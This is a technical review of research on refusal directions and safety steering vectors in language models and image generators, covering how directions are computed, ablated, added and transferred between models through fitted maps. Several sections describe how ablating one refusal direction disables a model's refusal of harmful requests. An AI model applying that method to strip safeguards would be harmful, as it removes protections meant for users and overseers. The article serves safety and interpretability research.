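# Transferring refusal directions and safety steering vectors between language models

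## Refusal directions, and why one model's vector does not fit another

A refusal direction is a vector inside a language model that controls whether the model declines a request. Chat models are trained to decline requests for help with harmful acts, and much of that behaviour appears to depend on a single measurable pattern in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Researchers can strengthen this pattern to make the model decline more often, or remove it so that the model mostly stops declining.

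If a vector found in one model has the same effect in another, developers could work out a safety intervention once, on a small model, and transfer it to larger ones. Successful transfer would also be evidence that separately trained models represent harm and refusal in similar ways, which would mean that a weakness in one open model may be a weakness in many. The source model is the model that supplies the vector, and the target model is the one that receives it.

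### Computing a refusal direction and using it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which the next layer reads. An activation's length, called the model's width, is the same at every layer, so every activation in a model is a point in a space of the same dimension.

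The usual recipe for a refusal direction is the difference in means. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels out what is specific to individual prompts, such as topic or phrasing, and leaves what separates the two sets. The sets can be small; *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 128 prompts of each kind. Different layers give different candidates for r, and researchers keep the one that changes behaviour most on held-out prompts.

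Steering adds the vector to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it towards complying. Ablating the direction removes it instead. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The dot product h · r̂ measures how far the activation h extends along the direction r̂. The subtraction reduces this to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusal, while ablating it tests whether the model needs it to refuse.

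In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models. Erasing one direction was enough to disable refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones, as Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) recount in *Turning the Spell Around*. Most later work on refusal inside models starts from that result, though *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each model from that model's own activations, known as a native direction. They showed that each model has such a direction but left open whether any two models have the same one.

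### Why the coordinates differ

The first obstacle is that models can have activations of different widths. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so a vector from one model cannot be added to an activation from the other.

Equal widths do not remove the problem, because the numbers in a vector mean something only relative to a model's own axes. Suppose someone takes a trained model and rotates its entire activation space, multiplying every activation by the same rotation matrix Q. They then adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the residual stream and reapplies it when it writes. The altered model gives the same answer to every prompt as before, yet its refusal direction is now Qr. Training scores a model on its outputs, so it has little reason to prefer one of these equivalent versions to another, and the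 random starting weights largely settle where a given run ends up. (The indifference is not perfect. Common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately, which gives the axes some significance.)

If two models' axes were unrelated, a refusal vector copied from one to the other would match the second model's own refusal vector no better than a random vector would. The standard measure of the match is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two random unit vectors in 5,120 dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 5,120 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/5,120. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√5,120,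 or about 0.014. Even a cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations above the mean for random vectors.

The cosine also determines roughly how much effect a copied vector has. Let c be the cosine between the copied unit vector and the native one. Adding the copy contributes a fraction c of the intended push along the native direction, while ablating it from an activation that lies along the native direction removes only c² of that activation. At c = 0.014, these are 1.4% and 0.02%, both negligible. At c = 0.3, addition keeps 30% of the push, and a larger α can make up the rest. Ablation removes only 9% and has no coefficient to increase. Addition should therefore tolerate a poor fit much better than ablation does, and a failed ablation is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated.

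Most later papers address this mismatch with a map, a function fitted on paired activations that converts the source model's coordinates into the target's. Two studies instead copied a vector without converting it.

### Copying a vector without a map

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked mainly with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model like LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, each using the whole sequence. The team computed a difference-in-means direction for LLaDA from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and tested it on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

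Ablating the direction in LLaDA cut the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 97% to 0%, and the share that the classifier Llama Guard 2 rated safe from 99% to 16%. The same vector, computed on English prompts, also worked on Chinese translations of the requests, where the share of answers with refusal phrases fell from 97% to 1%. It was evidently tied to something more general than English wording. The researchers then ablated it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, and found "no measurable change" on either measure, though they give no figures for this test.

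The test by Shnaidman and colleagues shows that LLaDA's vector, as a raw list of numbers, does not control refusal in Llama, but it leaves open whether Llama has an equivalent vector in other coordinates. Their conclusion that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models therefore goes further than the experiment supports. The rotation argument predicts a null result for any two separately trained models, even two with identical architectures, and the study has no such pair for comparison. It also used ablation, the operation that tolerates less mismatch, so the two models' directions could have a modest cosine and still produce no visible effect.

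The second study got the opposite result. Abu Shairah and colleagues wanted to make models safer, and they did so by editing weights permanently instead of intervening at run time. Their method, rank-one safety injection, changes every matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the unit-length difference-in-means direction and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ · x)ŝ to the matrix's normal output. This is a form of steering whose strength depends on the input.

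For the exchange, they chose Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which both have a hidden size of 5,120. They edited each model twice, once with its own vector and once with the other's. The table gives attack success rates on four of the six test sets. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge (here the classifier WildGuard) labels unsafe, so a lower rate is safer.

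| Target model and vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, unedited | 32.3 | 7.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 |
| 14B, own vector | 5.0 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 43.9 |
| 14B, vector from 32B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 32B, unedited | 42.0 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 83.3 |
| 32B, own vector | 21.7 | 12.2 | 19.9 | 72.6 |
| 32B, vector from 14B | 28.7 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 76.9 |

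Both models became safer with a vector taken from another model. The 14B model did better with the borrowed vector than with its own on every set except DAN, where the two tied. For the 32B model, the borrowed vector gave about two thirds of the gain from the model's own vector on DAN and three fifths on WildJailbreak. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 14B model went from 78.8 to 78.5 with the borrowed vector and the 32B model from 81.7 to 81.6.

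Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned a better and more distinct representation of safety. But a better vector helps the smaller model only if the two models at least partly share coordinates, which has yet to be shown. The researchers report neither the cosine between the two vectors nor a control that repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length. They randomised only the choice of layers to edit, and they did that in other models, using those models' own vectors.

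Without the control, the gain is hard to interpret. Perhaps the two Qwen models have partly common axes. Or perhaps an edit of this form and size makes a model less likely to go along with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards), whatever direction it uses. A side experiment by Shnaidman and colleagues is consistent with the second explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B, a vector computed from a single pair of prompts raised refusal of harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%, almost as much as the 99.5% they got from 50 pairs. They take this as a sign that the safety direction is a dominant feature of the activations, and it may be. But if the vector can be estimated so roughly with little loss, the choice of vector might also matter little. Unrelated vectors can affect safety scores. Shnaidman and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which seemingly benign directions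 substantially increased harmful compliance. Those directions made models less safe, so they do not explain the Qwen result, but they do show that the effect of an arbitrary vector needs to be measured.

A smaller gap is that the study doesn't report how often models edited with the exchanged vectors refused harmless requests. It gives only attack success rates and standard benchmark results, so a model that had become more likely to refuse requests of all kinds would look good in the table.

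More tests of this kind were possible. Abu Shairah and colleagues write that no two models in their main experiments had the same width, but Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both on their list, each have a width of 4,096 in Meta's published configurations.

### Base models and their chat versions

A chat model shares coordinate axes with its base model because it starts from the base model's weights. Developers first train the base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then post-train it into a chat model, typically by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by methods that reward preferred answers over rejected ones.

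Du and colleagues supply good evidence that a chat model inherits directions from its base model. They computed a truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements, and applied it unchanged to the official chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Used as a probe (a linear classifier that reads a property from activations), the base model's direction sorted the chat model's activations into true and false about as accurately as the chat model's own direction, with a gap of under four percentage points on all six datasets. Used for steering, it flipped the chat model's verdicts between true and false as effectively as the chat model's own direction, to within 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

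Unlike the truthfulness direction, the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the chat model. Du and colleagues measured how often answers opened with a refusal phrase, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The chat model refused 98% of the harmful prompts. Ablating its native refusal direction reduced this to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. On harmless prompts, adding the native direction produced refusals 100% of the time, compared with 8% for the base model's direction. The two directions had very low cosine similarity. Since the truthfulness result rules out a change to the whole representation space, post-training must have altered the refusal direction itself.

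Part of the problem, though, was the source vector. The base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, and ablating its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%, so the vector was unlikely to have much effect in another model.

A less prominent comparison in the same experiment had more encouraging results. It used the Tulu 3 fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's own chat version, which share a base model but had different post-training. Ablating the Tulu model's direction in Meta's model lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones from 0% to 98%. So a raw copy can work well between two models that have each learned to refuse, provided that they come from the same base model. Addition again worked better than ablation, and the gap was larger when the base model's vector was used in the Tulu model. Adding that vector led the model to refuse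 85% of harmless prompts, but ablating it left refusal of harmful ones at 99%. A partial overlap between the directions would explain this pattern, though nonlinear effects inside the model could also produce it.

Copying a refusal direction from a chat model to its base model succeeds more often than copying one from base to chat. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models already refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's direction raised refusals and ablating it nearly eliminated them. In the third base model, LLaMA 1 7B, adding the chat model's direction also raised refusals, but ablating either that direction or the base model's own did not significantly change how often it refused.

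Readers discussing the post objected that the pre-training text of recent "base" models may have included chatbot transcripts, or synthetic data resembling them, which would mean the models had already had some refusal training. In reply, Kissane and colleagues tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests. Some tendency to refuse therefore seems to come from ordinary text, but a much weaker one, and they add that this model often produced nonsense.

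Du and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Gemma pairs from base to chat and again found limited transfer. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the angle between the two directions cannot by itself explain why transfer works from chat to base but not from base to chat. A more likely explanation is that post-training strengthens the base model's limited refusal mechanisms and adds new ones. The chat model's direction would then cover the mechanisms the base model uses, but the base model's direction would miss most of those the chat model relies on.

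Models with public intermediate checkpoints help show where in training the change occurs. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the OLMo family through successive training stages. The base checkpoint's direction had a negligible effect on refusal. The direction found after supervised fine-tuning was effective, and the directions from that checkpoint and later ones aligned closely with the finished model's. Each stage continues training from the previous checkpoint.

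Refusal directions drift further apart between separate post-training runs from the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods, and the reasoning-trained version differed most from the rest. The ORPO runs used a different set of prompts, so the method was not the only thing that varied. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the plain fine-tune's direction and ORPO's fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Nguyen and colleagues did not steer one version with another's vector, but by the arithmetic above, ablating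 a vector with those cosines to the native direction would remove between 52% and 64% of the native component, a partial effect like that of the Tulu vector in Meta's chat model.

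## Fitting a map between two activation spaces

Fine-tuned versions of one base model share enough of their coordinates that a raw copy of a vector can work. For two models with separate origins, researchers first have to learn how the activations of one correspond to those of the other. They do this by giving both models the same text:

1. Pick one layer in each model and a set of anchor prompts for both models to read.
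2. Run both models on every anchor prompt and record one activation per prompt from each. This is the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens, since two models may split the same text into tokens that don't line up.
3. Fit a map that predicts the target's activation from the source's.
4. Apply the map to the source's refusal direction, which gives the transported direction.
5. Rescale the transported direction to suit the target, then steer with it.

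The anchor prompts need no labels and can all be harmless. If they are, only the source model has to be run on harmful prompts, because the direction is extracted from its activations.

The idea of transferring a safety intervention between models by calculation predates the work on refusal directions. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LM-Steer, which changes the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word. It replaces each vector e with e + εWe, where W is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this cut the probability of toxic output from 0.52 to 0.13. Han and colleagues report that they can convert a learned W for use in a model of another size by an explicit calculation, with no further training. LM-Steer works on output word vectors, whereas the maps below convert activations from inside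 the model.

### Ridge maps

Write x for a source activation and y for the target's activation on the same prompt. An affine map predicts

y ≈ Mx + b

with a matrix M and an offset b. From Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-14B, M has 5,120 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 21 million coefficients. Each row has 4,096 unknowns, and each anchor prompt supplies one equation for it. With fewer prompts than unknowns, infinitely many matrices fit the anchors perfectly, and most of them would predict badly on new text.

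Ridge regression settles the choice by adding a penalty to the squared prediction error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Subtract each model's mean activation, x̄ or ȳ, and make the centred activations the columns of two matrices, X and Y. The solution is

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

b = ȳ − Mx̄

where I is the identity matrix. Researchers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on held-out anchor prompts.

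The penalty shrinks the map most along the directions in which the anchors vary least. The principal components of the source activations are the perpendicular axes along which the anchors vary most, second most and so on. If e is the sum of the squared centred activations along one component, ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares solution for that component by e/(e + λ). Suppose two models have identical coordinates, so the correct map changes nothing, and e is 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second. With λ = 10, ridge keeps 91% of the first axis and 9% of the second. It maps the direction (1, 1) to (0.91, 0.09), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with the correct answer. This error can affect a refusal direction when all the anchors are harmless, because they may barely vary along the axis that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

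Another option is to reduce both sets of activations to their first k principal components before the ridge fit. Let the columns of P be the source's components and the columns of R the target's. The full map is then

M = RAPᵀ

where A is a k × k ridge map between the reduced activations. With k = 200, A has 40,000 coefficients instead of 21 million, so far fewer anchors are enough. The cost is a hard cut-off on top of ridge's gradual one. Any part of the refusal direction outside the source's first k components disappears, and the transported direction can't leave the target's first k. In the two-axis example, keeping one component leaves (1, 1) pointing along the first axis alone, at a cosine of 0.71 with the correct answer.

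### Rotation maps and small networks

A rotation map allows no stretching. It is the length-preserving matrix Q that brings QX as close as possible to Y, a task known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since Q can't change the size of X, the error depends only on how well QX lines up with Y. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance:

YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ

Q = UVᵀ

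The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the source space, and the columns of U are their partners in the target space. The diagonal matrix Σ gives how strongly each pair varies together. Q maps each source direction to its partner without changing its length. Q may include a reflection, which also preserves lengths and angles. If the models have different widths, a map from the wider model to the narrower one discards part of the source space, and a map in the other direction reaches only part of the target space.

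*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that as λ grows, the ridge map approaches YXᵀ/λ, which has the same paired directions as the rotation Q but keeps the strengths in Σ that Q drops. Q therefore gives a pair of directions that hardly varies over the anchors the same weight as the strongest pair, even if noise determined the match. Ridge nearly erases such a direction, while a rotation passes it on at full length, perhaps pointing the wrong way. A rotation also can't correct for a feature that takes up a large share of one model's activations and a small share of the other's.

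A small neural network can learn a nonlinear map between the two spaces. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained to predict centred target activations from centred source activations. Directions are harder to convert with a nonlinear map, because the same change in input can move the output by different amounts depending on the starting point. Poppi and colleagues feed the direction itself into the network as if it were an activation. This amounts to measuring a displacement from the average anchor prompt, and the result might differ for a prompt far from that average.

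### Steering directions and probes convert differently

With an affine map, the starting point doesn't matter. If steering moves a source activation from x to x + r, the matching target activation moves by

M(x + r) + b − (Mx + b) = Mr

The offset b cancels, and so does x. A steering direction r therefore goes through the forward map without its offset and becomes Mr.

A probe, written as a vector w, needs another rule, because the aim is to compute its score w · x from the target's activation y instead. That takes a reverse map, x ≈ Ky + k, which researchers fit in the same way with the models exchanged. Substituting it into the score gives

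w · x ≈ w · (Ky + k) = (Kᵀw) · y + w · k

The converted probe is Kᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The term w · k adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't affect AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) derive both rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* and credit them to Alan Chen and colleagues (2025).

The two rules can give quite different directions. Suppose the source direction is (1, 1), and the target has the same two features as the source but stretches the first axis by a factor of three, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (3x₁, x₂).

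- **Steering:** the direction becomes (3, 1). Moving the source from (2, 1) to (3, 2) corresponds to moving the target from (6, 1) to (9, 2).
- **Probing:** the score x₁ + x₂ is y₁/3 + y₂ in the target's coordinates, so the probe becomes (1/3, 1).

The cosine between the two results is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Using the steering rule for a probe can reverse how it ranks activations. The source activations (2, 0) and (0, 3) score 2 and 3. Their counterparts in the target, (6, 0) and (0, 3), get the same scores with the correct probe. With (3, 1), they score 18 and 3.

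When the map is a rotation Q between models of equal width, both rules give Qw, because the inverse of Q is Qᵀ and the transpose of Qᵀ is Q.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the choice of rule matters in real models. They used ridge maps to convert truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Probes converted into Gemma kept 86–91% of the native probe's advantage over guessing under the probe rule, but only between −10% and 17% under the steering rule, where a negative value means worse than guessing. Steering directions from Gemma had 62–81% of the native direction's effect under the steering rule and between −13% and 7% under the probe rule. The choice of rule made less difference between Llama and Qwen. Most of the length of Gemma's own mean difference lies along axes that carry little information about the concept, and the forward map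 into Gemma probably adds those same axes to a probe.

A rotation, tested only for probes, did about as well as ridge in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, which transferred sentiment probes into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76% of the native advantage, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge.

### Setting the length

The length of Mr is a poor guide to how strongly to steer the target model, because activations differ greatly in scale between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A rotation keeps the source vector's length, so a vector large enough to steer Llama would have no noticeable effect in Gemma. Ridge regression adjusts for scale, but it also shrinks the vector by an amount that depends on how much the anchors vary along it.

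Poppi and colleagues therefore take only the direction from the map and set the length separately:

v = β‖r‖ · Mr/‖Mr‖

β = median‖y − ȳ‖ / median‖x − x̄‖

The bars denote length, and the medians are taken over the anchor prompts. If centred activations in the target are typically four times as long as in the source, the transported vector is four times as long as the original. In one image generator, steering with the raw output of each map, without this rescaling, still reduced unsafe images, but the reduction was smaller and less consistent. Ablation doesn't need the rescaling because it uses only the unit vector.

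Even when the scale is matched, the best strength can differ between maps, so comparing them at a single strength may be unfair. Murphy and Brostow found this when they carried word vectors from language models into the vision part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, to change the object the model named. At one strength, ridge succeeded in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. When they chose the best strength for each map using separate calibration images, the rotation succeeded in 87% and ridge in 84%.

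### Rotation against ridge in language models

The vectors in that test came from a tool called the Jacobian lens, which assigns every word a vector at a chosen layer. It is the push that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current token or a later one:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output. J is the derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to the chosen layer's, averaged over many texts. Because each word has a vector in every model, words can replace anchor prompts.

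Murphy and Brostow fitted maps between 17 base models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Each of the 56 source–target pairs crossed model families. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than an unrelated word, so they compared the side effects of the transported vector and the target's native vector on 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

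| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaled axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation, words shuffled | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The shuffled control is strong because it uses the same vectors and the same kind of map but pairs each source word with the wrong target word. Its failure shows that the result depends on the correspondence between the models, and that an equally large but arbitrary shift in activations would not produce it.

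The map in the second row divides out the source's spread along each of its axes, rotates, then applies the target's spread. It performs almost as well as ridge, so most of ridge's advantage over a plain rotation comes from rescaling the axes. For the simpler goal of making the chosen word the model's top candidate, the plain rotation did slightly better than ridge in the middle layers, at 95.5% against 91.7%.

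Agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Rotated word vectors raised the score of the right class only 23% as much as the classifier's native vectors did, and vectors mapped with ridge regression raised it 27% as much. In the image generator SDXL, rotated vectors replaced the object in the picture with the intended one 55% of the time, compared with 66% for ridge and 89% for SDXL's native vectors. Shuffled maps and random directions did so at most 0.2% of the time.

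A word vector from the Jacobian lens is quite different from a refusal direction. It measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate, so it follows the probe rule under a change of coordinates, whereas a difference in means follows the steering rule. A smaller experiment by Murphy and Brostow used vectors more like refusal directions. They computed seven personality-trait vectors as differences between mean activations in four chat models and converted them with a rotation fitted on the activations of single words. On average, the converted vectors had 57% of the native vectors' effect, with a 95% interval of 38% to 78%. They excluded the trait words and words with the same stems from the fit, so the result is fair evidence that a general-purpose map can transfer a behavioural direction, though with a substantial loss of effect.

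### When a rotation is enough

An exact rotation between two sets of centred vectors exists, up to an overall change of scale, only if all their pairwise dot products agree up to that scale. Real models agree only approximately. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, work out how much error this allows. Suppose that both models have width D and that the dot products of matching pairs differ by a mean square of at most δ². Then the best rotation satisfies

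mean‖Qx − y‖² ≤ δ√(2D)

They prove that this bound is tight, meaning that some sets of vectors reach it. The dot product of two random unit vectors has a variance of 1/D, so δ is about √(2/D) for two unrelated sets. The bound then equals 2, the squared distance between unit vectors at right angles, so it guarantees only an average cosine of 0. Guaranteeing an average cosine of 0.9 requires a squared distance of 0.2, and therefore a δ ten times smaller than for unrelated sets. Real models may align better than this worst case. The guarantee also covers only the average over the anchors, so it doesn't ensure alignment along a refusal direction in which the anchors hardly vary.

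Murphy and Brostow partly explain why rotations do so well. The thought experiment in the previous section hid a rotation of the activation space by adjusting the model's weights. A stretch is much harder to hide because most language models rescale each activation to a fixed length before passing it to a layer. After a stretch, this step divides different activations by different amounts, which no fixed matrix can undo. They prove that with the most common form of rescaling, only rotations and uniform changes of scale leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Both preserve the angles between directions, so those angles are a real property of the model.

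This argument applies only to one model at a time, so it doesn't imply that two separately trained models have the same angles. For that claim, Murphy and Brostow rely on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models trained on different data converge on the same representation of the world. They leave testing their account to future work.

### A safety vector in image generators

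Poppi and colleagues compared all three kinds of map on a safety vector. They computed the vector in a language model from 1,000 pairs of image descriptions. Each pair describes a safe and an unsafe version of the same scene, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. The vector points from unsafe to safe, so it has the opposite sign to a refusal direction. It also has a different effect, making the generator draw a tamer picture instead of declining the request.

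The targets were four image generators. The steering acts on the text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. In two of the generators the encoder is a Qwen language model, so the source and target are more alike than a language model and an image generator would usually be. The team fitted the maps only on harmless text, using 27,000 Wikipedia passages and photo captions, and set the length of every transported vector to β‖r‖.

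The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The first number is the attack success rate, measured as the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts for which at least one of two automatic detectors flagged the generated image. The number in brackets is FID, which measures how much images generated from ordinary captions differ from a reference set. Lower is better for both.

| Vector | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
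|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 (29.2) | 28.6 (34.5) | 38.4 (31.5) | 30.4 (31.7) |
| Native | 8.5 (35.3) | 9.6 (43.5) | 16.3 (34.6) | 9.1 (42.1) |
| Random | 28.1 (31.8) | 29.9 (36.6) | 22.2 (42.1) | 17.1 (45.8) |
| Rotation | 3.8 (34.4) | 3.5 (49.1) | 8.7 (43.1) | 0.2 (73.5) |
| Ridge | 11.0 (35.5) | 12.4 (42.4) | 17.1 (33.9) | 10.5 (42.2) |
| Small network | 11.4 (34.4) | 12.4 (41.8) | 18.4 (33.6) | 12.1 (42.7) |

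The ridge map comes within three percentage points of the native vector in every case, with almost the same image quality, even though only the native vector needed unsafe prompts in the target model. The two Flux models give the clearest evidence of transfer, because a random vector has almost no effect on them. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector removes more than 40% of the unsafe images and makes ordinary images worse, so some of the improvement in those models probably comes from disturbing the generator.

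The rotation has the lowest attack success rate in every column, but partly because it damages the images. In Z-Image-Turbo it more than doubles FID, and detectors find little to flag in a badly degraded picture. Both vectors have the same length, so length can't explain the gap between rotation and ridge. The gap may arise because the rotation passes on weakly varying directions at full strength, which pushes activations to places they seldom go. Flux1-Schnell is an exception, because there the rotation improves safety a lot and does no more damage than the native vector. Even there, the rotation lost its lead on a second set of 1,000 prompts, with an attack success rate of 7.6% compared with 6.4% for ridge. Comparing the methods at equal image quality would be more informative than comparing them at equal vector length.

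The small network did no better than ridge regression, so Poppi and colleagues suggest that the transferable structure is largely linear. Their network is a weak test of this, though, because its hidden layer has only 1,024 units, compared with Llama's 4,096 coordinates, and so it can't reproduce even some linear maps.

Larger source models brought no consistent benefit. Moving from a 9B to a 27B Qwen model made almost no difference, and larger Llama and Mistral models preserved image quality better but left more unsafe images. The vectors also worked in a video generator, Wan2.2. The attack success rate there fell from about 75% to 7%, but this headline figure exaggerates the benefit because the 75% baseline comes from a generator steered towards unsafe content.

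The study's baselines include a random vector but no map fitted on mismatched prompts. A random vector spreads its length over all of the target's axes, including many along which activations hardly vary. A fitted map's output tends to lie along the axes on which the anchors vary most, and steering along those axes might change the images regardless of what the vector represents. A map fitted on mismatched prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of axes alone.

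## How the choice of fitting prompts can create an apparent transfer

Poppi and colleagues kept unsafe text out of their anchor prompts. Some studies of refusal instead fit the map on the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts that define the refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) moves refusal directions from transformers into other architectures using maps fitted on a shared set of harmful and harmless prompts. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) adds both kinds of prompt to a set of ordinary questions in some tests.

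A map fitted this way can turn a meaningless source vector into the target model's own refusal direction. The mapped vector steers the target well for that reason, so its success is not evidence about the source.

### An exact fit returns the native direction

Suppose a map predicts the target's activation exactly for every anchor prompt i:

Mxᵢ + b = yᵢ

Average both sides over the harmful anchors (H), and then over the harmless ones (N):

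M x̄_H + b = ȳ_H

M x̄_N + b = ȳ_N

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b:

M(x̄_H − x̄_N) = ȳ_H − ȳ_N

The left side is the transported direction, Mr_S, and the right side is the native direction, r_T. The argument doesn't depend on what the source's coordinates represent. It requires only an exact fit, which is nearly always possible when the number of anchor prompts is at most one more than the number of source coordinates. For a source with 4,096 coordinates, the limit is 4,097 prompts, and computing a refusal direction usually takes a few hundred.

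This example uses four prompts and three source coordinates. The source values are arbitrary and could be die rolls. In the target, the first coordinate marks harm and the second marks the topic.

| Prompt | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful 2 | (1, 2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless 1 | (3, 1, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless 2 | (5, 3, 4) | (0, 1) |

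The exact fit is

y₁ = −x₁ − x₂ − 4x₃ + 24

y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ + 7x₃ − 41

The source's mean difference is (−1.5, 0.5, 0). The map sends it to (1, 0), which is the target's native direction.

The map is useless on new prompts. If a fifth, harmless prompt gets the rolls (2, 6, 3), the map predicts 4 for a coordinate that should be 0. Steering, however, uses only the direction (1, 0), which works on new prompts as well as any native direction does. Testing the steering on held-out prompts therefore can't expose the problem, but measuring the map's prediction error on them can.

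### Least squares gives the same result without an exact fit

With more prompts than coordinates, an exact fit is usually impossible. Ordinary least squares still returns the native direction if the harmful/harmless label is an affine function of the source activations. Let zᵢ be 1 for a harmful anchor and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose that some vector a and constant c satisfy

zᵢ = a · xᵢ + c

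Write eᵢ = yᵢ − Mxᵢ − b for the map's errors. Least squares makes these errors sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every source coordinate, so they are also uncorrelated with any affine function of the coordinates:

Σ zᵢeᵢ = Σ (a · xᵢ + c)eᵢ = 0

Because z is 0 for harmless prompts, the left side is the sum of the errors over only the harmful prompts. The errors over the harmless prompts must then sum to zero as well. The map therefore predicts both class means exactly, even if it has some error on every individual prompt, and again Mr_S = r_T.

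In real models the label is only approximately affine. Let R² be the share of the label's variance that the best affine function of the source activations explains. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless anchors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖Mr_S − r_T‖ ≤ 2√((1 − R²) · mean‖e‖²)

At R² = 0.99, the transported direction differs from the native one by at most a fifth of the map's typical error on a single prompt. A ridge penalty adds further error, which is small when λ is small.

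A source model meets this condition if it separates the two sets of anchors by any linear feature, such as harm, length or writing style. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that surface cues help to separate the two datasets they use for the fit, AdvBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions). The anchors also don't have to be the prompts that define the refusal direction, because other prompts of the same two kinds have nearly the same class means.

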